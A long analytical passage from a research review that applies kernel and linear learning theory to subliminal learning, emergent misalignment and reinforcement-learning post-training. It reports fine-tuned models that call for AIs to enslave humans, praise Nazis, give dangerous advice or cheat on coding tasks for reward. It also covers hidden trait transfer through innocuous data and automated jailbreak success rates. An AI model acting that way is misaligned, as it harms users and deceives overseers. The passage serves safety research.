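Each pair can move the model only slightly toward the trait and still have an effect, because these small movements add up faster than random ones. Suppose each pair moves the model by 0.01 toward the trait and by 1 in a random direction. The total movement toward the trait grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the total random movement grows with its square root. The two are equal after 10,000 pairs, and after a million the movement toward the trait is ten times larger. One interpretation, from MIT lecture notes, is that such effects amplify tendencies the model already had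 rather than giving it new ones.

Data chosen in this way made different student models sycophantic or misaligned. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* also reports that normal-looking text passed positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin from one model family to another.

These results don't contradict the theorem, but they make the early failures between base models less reassuring. In the example with one number as output, the trait passes whenever the kernels of teacher and student have the same sign. There is little reason to expect two unrelated models to connect owls with the same numbers. But both models learned from similar text, so in ordinary language they may connect the same opinions with the same phrases. Blank and colleagues have evidence for the claim about numbers. Steering Qwen or OLMo, another open-weight model, toward a trait helped it predict numbers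 from its own instructed copy, but steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's.

### Is LoRA the cause?

Nief and colleagues argue that LoRA produces the whole effect. In their experiments on Qwen, the cat preference transferred best with LoRA of rank 8, and the eagle, owl and wolf preferences with rank 64. Higher ranks weakened the transfer, and full fine-tuning eliminated it. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning.

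Preferences pass at every rank, and under full fine-tuning too, when the learning rate is tuned for each rank and the student trains on several hundred thousand examples or more. Both groups trained on about 10,000 examples, and the optimal learning rate depends on the rank. Transfer under full fine-tuning is consistent with the theorem, which applies to that case, and with the digit networks, which don't use LoRA. The noise in Chen and colleagues' model suggests that a student with more trainable weights may need more data before the trait stands out, because it has more directions in which to fit accidents of the sample.

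Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that the trait depends on the system prompt, is harder to dismiss. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which tells the model its name and maker, named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when that prompt was present. With an empty system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Switching on the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect in the cat and eagle students. A measured kernel could represent this, because prompts that share those words can share gradients. To forecast the trait's spread, a company would have to measure the kernel with every system prompt it cared about.

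### Ten generations

Developers increasingly train models on other models' outputs, so a trait might pass down a long chain. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Qwen to prefer owls and used each as the first teacher in a chain. At every generation, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers generated by the previous model, after filtering them. The three first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because more of their output passed the filter, so the preference might fade faster in other chains.

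If each generation kept the same 55.6% of the preference, only 0.3% would be left after ten. The linear theory allows a slower decline, because each direction of the trait has its own rate of loss. Suppose half of the trait lies in directions that keep 90% per generation and half in directions that keep 10%. The total falls to 50% after one generation and 17% after ten. I chose these numbers rather than fitting them to data, and the share of answers mentioning owls needn't be proportional to the trait. But the example shows that the linear theory can produce a steep first drop followed by a slow decline without extra assumptions.

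Vo and colleagues also found that a behavioral test can miss the trait. Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every prompt.

### Related traits

Testing a student only for its teacher's trait may miss the trait that increased most. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 favorite colors, animals or cities and measured how the student's log-probability of naming each of the 30 changed. The results form a trait-transfer matrix, with a row for each teacher's trait and a column for each answer. Related traits cluster together. For example, a teacher whose favorite color is emerald can make its student favor green more than emerald. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

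This looks like bad news for a theorem that says students move toward their teachers, but the theorem allows it. For teachers and students that each take one small step, the gain in trait b from a teacher with trait a is proportional to

(Jg_a) · (Jg_b)

where g_a and g_b are the gradients of the two traits and J again translates weight changes into changes in the numbers. Two traits therefore pass into each other if they affect the numbers in similar ways. Suppose emerald changes two number outputs by (1, 0) and green changes them by (2, 1). An emerald teacher then raises emerald by 1 and green by 2, while a green teacher raises green by 5 and emerald by 2.

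The one-step formula implies that the matrix is symmetric and that two traits can't each raise the other more than they raise themselves. Zhao and Zhong's matrix is generally not symmetric, so the formula is at best an approximation for their students, which trained for up to three epochs.

The theory also predicts that traits with more similar effects on the teacher's numbers should transfer more to each other. Zhao and Zhong measured nearly this similarity. Across twelve settings, its correlation with the transfer matrix ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. Steering the untrained model with the teacher's vector did better, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81. Two measures based on "entangled" tokens, numbers the model associates with a trait, mostly did poorly. The theory therefore does help forecast transfer in language models, but a simpler test again forecasts it better.

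The order of learning also fits the theory. Students shifted first toward a family of related traits and later toward more specific ones, as we would expect if related traits share the strong directions and differ in the weak ones.

Egan and colleagues use another consequence of the theory to look for a teacher's hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. If a teacher leaves its trait in everything it writes, then students trained on its answers to different tasks should all change in one common direction, while their task skills vary. The method averages the students' weight changes and gives less weight to directions in which they differ. On Qwen, it recovered animal preferences, and removing the direction it found suppressed those preferences with almost no loss of performance. The method always returns some direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still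 has to amplify that direction in the model and judge whether the change in behavior is a disposition or just a skill.

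## Experiments on narrow training that changes broad behavior

Unlike the data in subliminal learning, which show no sign of the trait they pass on, the training data in emergent misalignment are visibly bad, and the puzzle is how far the bad behavior spreads. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for simple Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Owain Evans, who worked on the experiment, described it in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*. The user in these examples seems to be a beginner, and the assistant doesn't mention the flaw. The researchers then asked the trained model neutral questions unrelated to code. When they asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it sometimes answered that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. It also expressed admiration for the Nazis and gave dangerous advice without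 any warning.

A model trained on secure code showed essentially none of this, and neither did a model trained to write insecure code when the user had asked for it and explained why. A third comparison model, trained to comply with harmful requests, behaved very differently from the original insecure-code model, which still refused most such requests.

The second of these controls is a hard test for any theory based on similarity, because the bad code is much the same whether or not the user asks for it. The formula for one step of fine-tuning can explain the difference, because it makes the effect of a training example proportional to its residual, the gap between the model's prediction and the target. The residual is large when nobody asked for the flaw. It is small when the user did, because a good assistant already gives requested insecure code a fairly high probability, so training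 on that code changes little.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions that the researchers picked afterward for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions that they had registered in advance. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the effect. Expert intuition is therefore a weak baseline here, and a theory that had predicted the effect would have been useful.

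### When the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on secure code and another on insecure code. They counted only the difference between the two copies as emergent misalignment, because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behavior. For the open-weight models, they ran this comparison twice with different random seeds. Given the prompt "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", one model's secure-code copy answered "end the friendship", while its insecure-code copy described a revenge killing.

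The effect reappeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open-weight models showed it both times. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it only once.

The misalignment also appeared late. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint at which they were no more misaligned than the secure-code models. Evans described a more gradual process, in which misaligned answers and insecure code became more likely together, and the log-probabilities differed from the secure-code model's very early in training.

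A kernel that never changes can produce both patterns. Suppose training raises the log-odds of insecure code and of malicious answers by equal amounts, from starting rates of 12% and 0.1%. After the log-odds rise by 4, the model writes insecure code 88% of the time and gives malicious answers only 5% of the time. After they rise by another 2, the rates are 98% and 29%. The second rise takes more than four times as many steps as the first, because the model has nearly learned the task and the residual is small. Anyone counting malicious answers would see misalignment emerge after the task was learned, although two-thirds of the shift in log-odds had already happened by then.

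This makes early stopping look less safe than it does from the counts alone. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of seven affected runs, stopping early avoided measurable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. But if the log-odds had already risen a long way, a little more training or an unusual prompt could make the misalignment appear. They found some evidence of this under adversarial prompts, where one model stopped early behaved much like its fully trained version, though another behaved like its secure-code version.

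Superficial properties of the data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. Most of this effect depended on the length of the responses. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Human-written data can also cause broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both the most downvoted and the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the upvoted ones caused less.

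### A formula for spillover

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, offer an explanation of emergent misalignment based on similarity between features. A language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent different features must overlap. Training that strengthens one feature therefore also strengthens features with similar directions.

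Their derivation takes two steps. Let h be the model's internal activation at some layer, d the direction of the insecure-code feature and dⱼ the direction of another feature. Suppose fine-tuning pushes the activation along d:

Δh ≈ αd

where α is the size of the push. The strength of feature j is the inner product of its direction with the activation, so it changes by

Δfⱼ ≈ α⟨dⱼ, d⟩

If the two directions have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.2, strengthening the insecure-code feature by 10 strengthens the other feature by 2. If the directions are at right angles, strengthening one feature does not change the other.

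To measure the overlap, Minegishi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They took the 100 features that best distinguished insecure from secure code, and the 100 that best distinguished toxic from harmless text. For each model, they averaged the highest cosines between features in the two groups. The table compares these averages with the number of misaligned answers after fine-tuning.

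| Model | Cosine with toxic features: insecure code | Cosine with toxic features: secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 0.047 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 0.044 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 0.051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 0.076 | 81 | 11 |

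In every model, insecure code lies closer to toxicity than secure code does. Within the Gemma family, models with higher cosines also give more misaligned answers. This pattern doesn't hold across families, since Llama has by far the highest cosine but gives fewer misaligned answers than three of the other four models. The formula allows for this because α can differ between models, but then we can't predict how misaligned a model will become from the cosine alone. The cosines also overstate the typical overlap, since they describe each feature's closest match.

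Gemma-2 2B gave more misaligned answers after training on wrong health, career or legal advice than after training on insecure code. The features for wrong advice were also closer to the toxic features (0.25 to 0.28).

The researchers then used the geometry to filter data. They mixed secure and insecure examples, removed the half whose features were most similar to toxic ones, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57 (34.5%), while removing a random half left 84. Filtering with a language model that read the examples left 59, so the geometry had only a small advantage in this test. Minegishi and colleagues say their evidence is mainly correlational, since they haven't moved features closer together or farther apart to see whether that changes misalignment.

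Their formula is the linear model from the earlier sections applied to features. But it treats the activation as if training changed it directly, when training really changes weights, and so it doesn't give the prompts on which the change will appear. We can add this for a single layer that turns its input x into h = Wx. If pushing h along d lowers the loss on a training prompt, one gradient step changes W by αdxᵀ. On another prompt, whose input to the layer is x′, feature j then changes by

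Δfⱼ(x′) ≈ α ⟨dⱼ, d⟩ (x·x′)

The first product determines which features training strengthens, and the second determines the prompts on which it strengthens them. Even if the features for insecure code and toxicity were very similar, training on insecure code could have no effect on responses to political prompts if the layer's inputs for coding and political prompts were at right angles. A researcher would need both products to forecast emergent misalignment.

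### Which prompts the change reaches

Li and colleagues measured something close to the second similarity in the distance study described at the start. The average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answers was −0.07 in the original models and −0.73 after fine-tuning.

They didn't derive their measure from a theory of training, but kernel regression gives a reason why it might work. If all n training examples have the same coefficient α, and the kernel is the inner product of activations, then

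f(x) = α(x₁·x + … + xₙ·x) = nα(μ·x)

where μ is the center of the training data. The predicted change depends only on how well the new prompt lines up with that center. The first step of gradient descent has this form when the model makes the same error on every example. Li and colleagues used the cosine, which also divides by the lengths of μ and x.

Their success is therefore consistent with a solvable model, but they used only a measured similarity, and the result can depend on which measure is chosen. With Euclidean distance instead of the cosine, the correlation changed sign for Gemma trained on insecure code, because the lengths of the activations dominated the result. Kernel theory would specify in advance that the similarity to use is the inner product of gradients.

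One of their checks weakens the result for three of the four datasets, the medical, financial and sports advice. Open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to these datasets, and they give a model more room to say something evil. Distance may have predicted evil answers partly because it picked out open-ended prompts. The insecure code dataset didn't have this problem.

The form of a prompt may matter more than its topic. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Rewriting advice as code sharply reduced misalignment on the usual test questions, which are not about code, and rewriting code as advice increased it. Evans reported that models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when a question was formatted as a coding task.

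Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated task from topic more carefully. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), trained models on bad answers from one of the 12 combinations, and tested them on all 12. Misalignment spread more to prompts that shared the task than to prompts that shared the topic. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring was more likely to misbehave when tutoring someone in finance than when summarizing a medical text. For the medical puzzle, this suggests that asking for advice on how to vote may be riskier than asking for a summary of a medical article.

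They found the same pattern in an artificial language, where they could set how similar topics and tasks were. They pretrained a small transformer from scratch for this experiment. Each task had two consistent ways of answering, such as giving the first or last item in a sequence. They called one way "aligned" and the other "misaligned", though neither was better. After they trained the model to answer the "misaligned" way on one combination of topic and task, it began to answer that way on others. Similarity of task affected this spread more than similarity of topic, and the behavior spread further from tasks that the model had learned well. The language had no characters who could be good or evil, so a broad switch of behavior doesn't require a persona in the ordinary sense.

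Askin and colleagues also had a misaligned teacher pass its behavior on to students. With the teacher held fixed, changing the training data changed how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined where it appeared. We would expect something similar from the theorem about subliminal learning, because the student's step depends on both how the teacher's weights changed and how much of that change shows in the data. But Askin and colleagues didn't calculate either quantity, so their experiment doesn't test the theorem.

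Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts a question's score after fine-tuning from the model's activations before fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, it explained 20–50% of the variation in scores between questions. Fitting the formula requires some scores from the fine-tuned model, so a company could use it to extend a test from a few hundred questions to thousands, but not to decide whether to run the training.

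The same limit applies to a second method from Li and colleagues. Adding a few random tokens to a prompt sometimes changed how evil the answers were, and distance predicted these changes poorly. A direction fitted by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, predicted them better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. Ridge regression is one of the solvable models in this field, but Li and colleagues used it to summarize results statistically, not as a theory of how the language model learned.

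### Comparing gradients

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, came closest to measuring the kernel itself. For one layer and one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the product of the layer's input x and the gradient δ at its output. The inner product of two examples' gradients is therefore

(δ·δ′)(x·x′)

which has the same two factors as the extended spillover formula. Reddy and colleagues added up such terms over the last four blocks of a network, after compressing the gradients to save memory.

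Reddy and colleagues collected harmful answers to ordinary questions from two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code. They took 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples and computed how similar each example's gradient was to those of the harmful answers. If the theory is right, the insecure examples should score higher. They measured how often a random insecure example outscored a random secure one, which would happen half the time by chance.

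In the fine-tuned models, it happened 60.4% of the time for Qwen and 86.5% for Mistral. But when they computed the gradients in the same two models before fine-tuning, the figures were 55.2% and 43.1%. For Mistral, the secure examples looked slightly more dangerous than the insecure ones.

This counts against forecasts from a fixed kernel, because the measurement fails before fine-tuning, the only time it could serve as a forecast. The later success may partly reflect familiarity, since by then the models had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones. The link also depends on the model. When Reddy and colleagues used the fine-tuned Qwen to compare the code with Mistral's harmful answers, the insecure examples scored higher than the secure ones only 24.7% of the time.

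I don't think the result refutes the kernel account, because the test may have been too crude. A harmful answer differs from code in tone, length, vocabulary and many other ways, and its gradient reflects all of them along with its harmfulness. A sharper test would subtract the gradient of a harmless answer to the same question, which would cancel most of these differences. The researchers also used only the last four blocks of each network, and an association between bad code and bad character might lie in earlier blocks. Still, anyone who wants to predict emergent misalignment from gradients has to explain why this test found almost nothing.

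Gradients measured before training did work for a related problem, which is that even harmless-looking instruction data can make a model easier to manipulate into answering dangerous requests. Reddy and colleagues took Tulu 3, a public collection of about 939,000 training examples, and compared each example's gradient with those of known unsafe answers. They computed the gradients on a small Qwen model that they had not fine-tuned on either set of data. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers and trained three other small models on the rest.

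The table shows how often an automated attack, which adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request, succeeded against the resulting models.

| Model | All the data | Filtered by a language model's judgment | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

A similarity computed before training identified data that affects a disposition better than a judge that read the data. The task was easier than predicting emergent misalignment, because the unsafe answers and most of the training examples were both replies to ordinary requests. The method also ranks examples but doesn't predict how much removing them will lower the attack rate. When the researchers removed 40% of Llama's data instead of 20%, the benefit disappeared.

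### Why the broad solution wins

Similarity can explain why bad behavior spreads, but a model could in principle learn to misbehave only on medical questions. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* investigates why it usually doesn't. Soligo and colleagues produced a narrowly misaligned model by adding a penalty for changing its answers outside the training domain, then compared it with a broadly misaligned one. The broad solution was more efficient, meaning it fitted the data better for a given size of weight change. It also achieved a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations of the weights.

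A minimum-norm learner has two of these three properties. In the earlier example with medical prompts, with a = 3, the broad solution was (0.3, 0.1) and the narrow one was (0, 1), which requires moving the weights about three times as far. The broad solution is also more robust in this example. If we shift each solution at right angles to itself by a tenth of its length, the broad solution still outputs exactly 1 on medical prompts, because it points in the same direction as those prompts and the shift is therefore at right angles to them too. The narrow solution becomes (0.1, 1) or (−0.1, 1), and its output changes to 1.3 or 0.7.

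The linear model doesn't explain the broad solution's lower loss as well. In the linear model, both solutions fit the data perfectly, and training reaches the broad one only because it is closer to the starting point. In language models, the broad solution also fits the narrow data better. One possible reason is that a narrowly misaligned model has to identify which questions are medical, and its mistakes greatly increase its loss. Suppose a broad model gives the target answer a probability of 50% on every medical question. A narrow model gives it 60% on nine questions out of ten, but mistakes the tenth for an ordinary question and gives the target answer only 1%. The narrow model has the higher average probability, 54%, but its average cross-entropy loss is 0.92, compared with 0.69 for the broad model.

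I'm not sure this is the explanation, because language models are very good at recognizing medical questions. The penalty used to produce the narrow model might also have kept it from fitting the data as well as a narrow model can. In either case, minimum norm can't fully explain why training produces the broad solution.

Soligo and colleagues also found that the broad direction has more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. This may be their most important result for the theory, because the result in the medical example depends on a, the strength of what medical and other prompts share, and the mathematics doesn't determine its value. If pretraining makes general misbehavior a strong feature, a could be as large as the theory needs.

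Two other experiments bear on whether a different training procedure would find the narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning-rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice, and no run fitted the data equally well while behaving much better elsewhere. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* reports that, across LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50. A linear theory would more naturally predict that misalignment levels off at high rank, where LoRA approaches full fine-tuning. The peak might depend on the learning rate, as it did for subliminal learning. Low rank isn't necessary for the effect, since the models in the distance study were fully fine-tuned.

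### The evidence for personas

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment by saying that the model has taken on a different character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the most general version of this explanation. On its account, post-training selects the Assistant from the characters that the model learned in pretraining, and refines it. Training the Assistant to act out of character then gives the model evidence that the Assistant is a different sort of character from the one it had been simulating.

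Evans offered a similar explanation in his talk. An aligned assistant is unlikely to slip a security flaw into a beginner's code, whereas a malicious one might well do so. Each training step therefore makes the assistant slightly more malicious, and the data contain no examples of good behavior to counteract this.

We can build a small solvable model of this by treating training as Bayesian inference about the assistant's character. Suppose the model starts with odds of a million to one against a malicious assistant, and each insecure answer is ten times as likely from a malicious assistant as from a good one. After six examples the odds are even, and after ten they are ten thousand to one in favor of a malicious assistant. If the user had asked for the flaw, both characters would be about equally likely to supply it and the odds would hardly move, which matches the control experiment.

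However, a third character, who is good except when writing code, explains the data just as well as the malicious one. More examples don't change the odds between these two, so the outcome depends on which was more plausible to begin with. The persona account has the same problem as the arguments about scheming. It predicts broad misalignment only if pretraining made the thoroughly malicious character more plausible than the one who is malicious only in code. That seems likely to me, given how people write fiction, but someone would have to measure it.

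The best direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most and strengthened each one in the original model. Ten had an especially strong effect on misalignment. Adding the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

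This feature was active in all the misaligned models they examined, and it sometimes revealed misalignment before their usual tests did. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models they had trained to give bad answers. Training the insecure-code model on 200 good examples fully suppressed its misalignment, which is easier to explain if the model had adopted a different persona than if it had learned thousands of bad behaviors separately.

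Changing the feature changed the behavior, so the feature is a cause of the behavior and not just correlated with it. But Wang and colleagues found the feature by studying models that were already misaligned, and their work doesn't provide a way to calculate from a new dataset how strongly training will activate it.

The toxic feature also doesn't fully explain emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features whose activity falls during fine-tuning, and reports that restoring some of them realigned the models. Suppressing the same features in the original model often did little to misalign it. In a summary of its theory, the *persona selection model*, Anthropic wrote that it was confident that persona selection is an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that it is a complete explanation.

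Another explanation is that narrow fine-tuning simply erodes a model's earlier alignment training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. In support of this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned got worse by a larger amount, though they warn that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. But Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Evans also reported the effect in base models, which have had no post-training, when the questions imitated the format of the training data. Erosion may contribute to emergent misalignment, but it can't be the only cause.

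### The case against a single evil persona

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a generally evil persona. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models that were not fine-tuned but were either instructed to be evil or given eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. If fine-tuning merely turned on an evil persona, they reasoned, all these models should misbehave on the same prompts.

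In the fine-tuned models, evil answers became less common with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. But the average was −0.08 for the instructed models and +0.43 for those given examples. Individual results varied a lot, and one instructed model had a correlation of −0.66, about the same as its fine-tuned version.

This is good evidence against a persona that is either on or off, but weaker evidence against one whose strength varies from prompt to prompt. The distances were measured from the insecure code, which the prompted models had never seen, so there was little reason for their answers to depend on them. A strong instruction can also hide a trend by pushing almost every answer to the extreme. Suppose the log-odds of an evil answer start at −5 on two prompts, and a persona adds s on one and 3s on the other. If s is 1, the rates of evil answers are 2%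 and 12%, but if s is 10, both are over 99%. The instructed models were more evil on average than the fine-tuned ones (50 against 28 on a scale of 100), but the models with eight examples were less evil (17), so this effect can't explain the result for the models with examples.

A second finding is harder to reconcile with one shared persona. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different bad datasets develop nearly the same misalignment direction in their activations. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets with the same format. In Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77. But the directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.04. In Qwen, even rewriting the medical advice as code reduced the cosine with the original direction to 0.46.

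They then removed these directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which originally gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction cut the rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

This conflicts with the simplest reading of Wang and colleagues' results, in which one toxic feature is responsible for the effect whatever the training data. The two groups studied different models and extracted their directions differently, so both could be right. A model might have several bad characters, and training on code might bring out a different one than training on advice. A direction computed from a model's answers could also mix character with format, and the differences in format might hide what the two models have in common. Zhang and colleagues suggest that personas may be a high-level description of correlations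 that doesn't identify the mechanism.

### A persona as a direction in the kernel

The persona and similarity accounts are less opposed than this dispute suggests. As an earlier section showed, a persona that affects many prompts increases the kernel's similarity between them, and increases it more for prompts the persona influences more. If those prompts also tend to be near the training data, misalignment will fade with distance from that data even though a persona produces it. Two personas would contribute two separate directions, and training on code or on advice could strengthen either one.

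On this view, the toxic feature found by Wang and colleagues would be all or part of one of the kernel's strong eigenmodes, though nobody has shown this. A researcher could test it by computing the original model's kernel between bad-advice examples and political answers, with and without the toxic direction in the activations. If the persona and kernel accounts describe the same thing, removing that direction should eliminate most of the similarity between the examples and the answers.

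The gradient measurements suggest how this could go wrong. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining data, so the toxic persona feature probably existed before fine-tuning. Yet in the models that Reddy and colleagues examined, the gradients of insecure code and of harmful answers were barely related until after fine-tuning. Both could be true if the persona is present from the start but bad code becomes connected to it only during fine-tuning. A kernel measured before fine-tuning would then include the persona but fail to predict the spillover from code to harmful answers. Measuring the gradients at successive checkpoints would show when the connection forms, and whether it forms before the first malicious answers appear.

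## Reinforcement learning, reward hacking and context

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores given to its own answers, so its training data change as it learns. Kernel regression starts from a fixed list of inputs and targets, but here the list isn't complete until training ends. The objection that solvable models leave out post-training is therefore strongest for reinforcement learning.

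### How a reward changes the training signal

The basic algorithm is REINFORCE, which follows the gradient of the expected reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains that modern methods build on it. Suppose a model cheats on a coding task with probability p, and only cheating earns a reward. The log-odds of cheating then rise at a rate proportional to

p(1 − p)

If someone instead fine-tuned the model on written examples of cheating, the rate would be proportional to 1 − p. Reinforcement learning adds the factor of p because the model can learn from a cheat only when it produces one.

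This factor makes the starting point far more important. In matching units of time, a model that cheats 0.1% of the time reaches 50% after about 8 units of supervised fine-tuning, but after about 1,010 units of reinforcement learning. If it starts at 1%, the times are about 6 and 108. To forecast when a model will learn to cheat, a company would need to know how often it already cheats, which is hard to measure when the rate is low. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a related limit on ability. In the worst case, when the reward depends only on the final outcome, any method may need exponentially many scored answers to improve much on the base model.

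A learned reward adds a second problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can fit its original data well and still fail on the answers the optimized model produces. If training includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw that makes the reward model overrate it by 1 point, and all other answers score 0. With β = 0.1, the exploit makes up 96% of the optimized model's answers. The reward model's mean squared error rises from 0.001 to 0.96, although the reward model hasn't changed.

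*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes a simplified reward model and measures its error after a shift of this kind. However, the paper's ideal target shifts the data toward answers with a high *true* reward. Exploits that only look good stay rare under that shift, so the reward model's errors on them add little to the measured error.

### The RL perceptron and its successors

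*The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) solves an early model of learning from rewards. A student makes T yes-or-no decisions, each about a fresh random input, and a hidden teacher defines the correct answers. The student never sees these answers. In the basic version, it earns a reward only if it gets all T decisions right.

When the inputs have very many dimensions, two numbers describe the student's progress: the length of its weight vector and its overlap with the teacher's. If ρ is the cosine between the two vectors, the chance of a correct decision is P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, and the overlap grows at a rate proportional to

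(1 + ρ) P^(T−1)

With 12 decisions, the overlap grows about 1,250 times faster when the student gets 90% of decisions right than when it is guessing. The theory therefore predicts a long plateau followed by rapid learning, and simulations with 900 input dimensions matched this closely.

If the student in the model can earn a reward by getting only some of its decisions right, it learns faster at first but ends up with a worse policy, because some wrong decisions are also rewarded. Patel and colleagues found the same trade-off in the video game Bossfight, where agents that trained with one life learned more slowly but eventually outperformed agents that trained with four. Penalties for failure can shorten the plateau, but large ones can trap the student in a poor solution.

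For tractability, the model assumes that the student's decisions don't affect its later inputs and that all inputs come from one distribution. It can therefore show how a lax reward harms performance on a task, but not whether a habit learned on that task would spread to others.

*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) derives a formula for training an infinitely wide network to estimate the value of each action when the data and targets change during training. It applies the formula to a small grid world in which an agent must find a key and open a door. The choice and order of the data affect the result, but the kernel stays fixed, so changing the data doesn't by itself invalidate kernel theory. However, the next batch depends on what the agent does, so one has to run the agent to know which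 data to put into the formula.

### Kernel predictions for language models

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, extends the formula for one step of fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. In the earlier notation, the log-probabilities on a prompt x change by approximately

η × average of [reward × A(x) K(x, x₁) d]

The average is over answers the model generates. K is the empirical kernel, x₁ is a training prompt plus the answer so far, and d is the residual with its sign reversed. A full answer contributes one such term per token. *TraPO* (2025) uses a similar formula for how training on one question changes the answers to another.

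Tomihari splits the kernel into two parts, one of which is the inner product of the model's final features in the two contexts. When this inner product is positive, that part raises the rewarded token's score more than any other token's, whatever the context. In Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-3B, the average cosine between the features of different samples was above 0.6, and the lowest was positive. Tomihari concludes that reinforcement learning tends to make models more confident and their answers less varied.

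Experiments on Pythia-2.8B matched the analysis. The probabilities for the first token of an answer became steadily more concentrated during training, and different answers to the same prompt became more alike. Training the output layer first, an idea that came from the analysis, sped up the later gains in reward.

These checks give the kernel account only modest support. Researchers already knew that reinforcement learning reduces variety, and the argument has a gap because the pushes cancel on average when every answer earns the same reward. With two tokens at 90% and 10%, for example, the first gets a push of 0.1 nine times out of ten and the second gets a push of 0.9 one time in ten, so their average pushes are equal. Apart from sampling noise, probability concentrates only when rewards differ, and almost any account of reinforcement learning would predict that. Tomihari's experiments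 also don't test values or other dispositions.

A second analysis offers something closer to a forecast. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, studied training in which a fixed rule scores the answers, such as whether a math solution is correct. Across 13 setups, most weights and log-probabilities moved along nearly straight lines, with the line typically explaining over 70% of the variation. For weights under supervised fine-tuning, the figure was around 40%. They also prove that in lazy training, the update stays close to

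√(p/(1 − p)) × v

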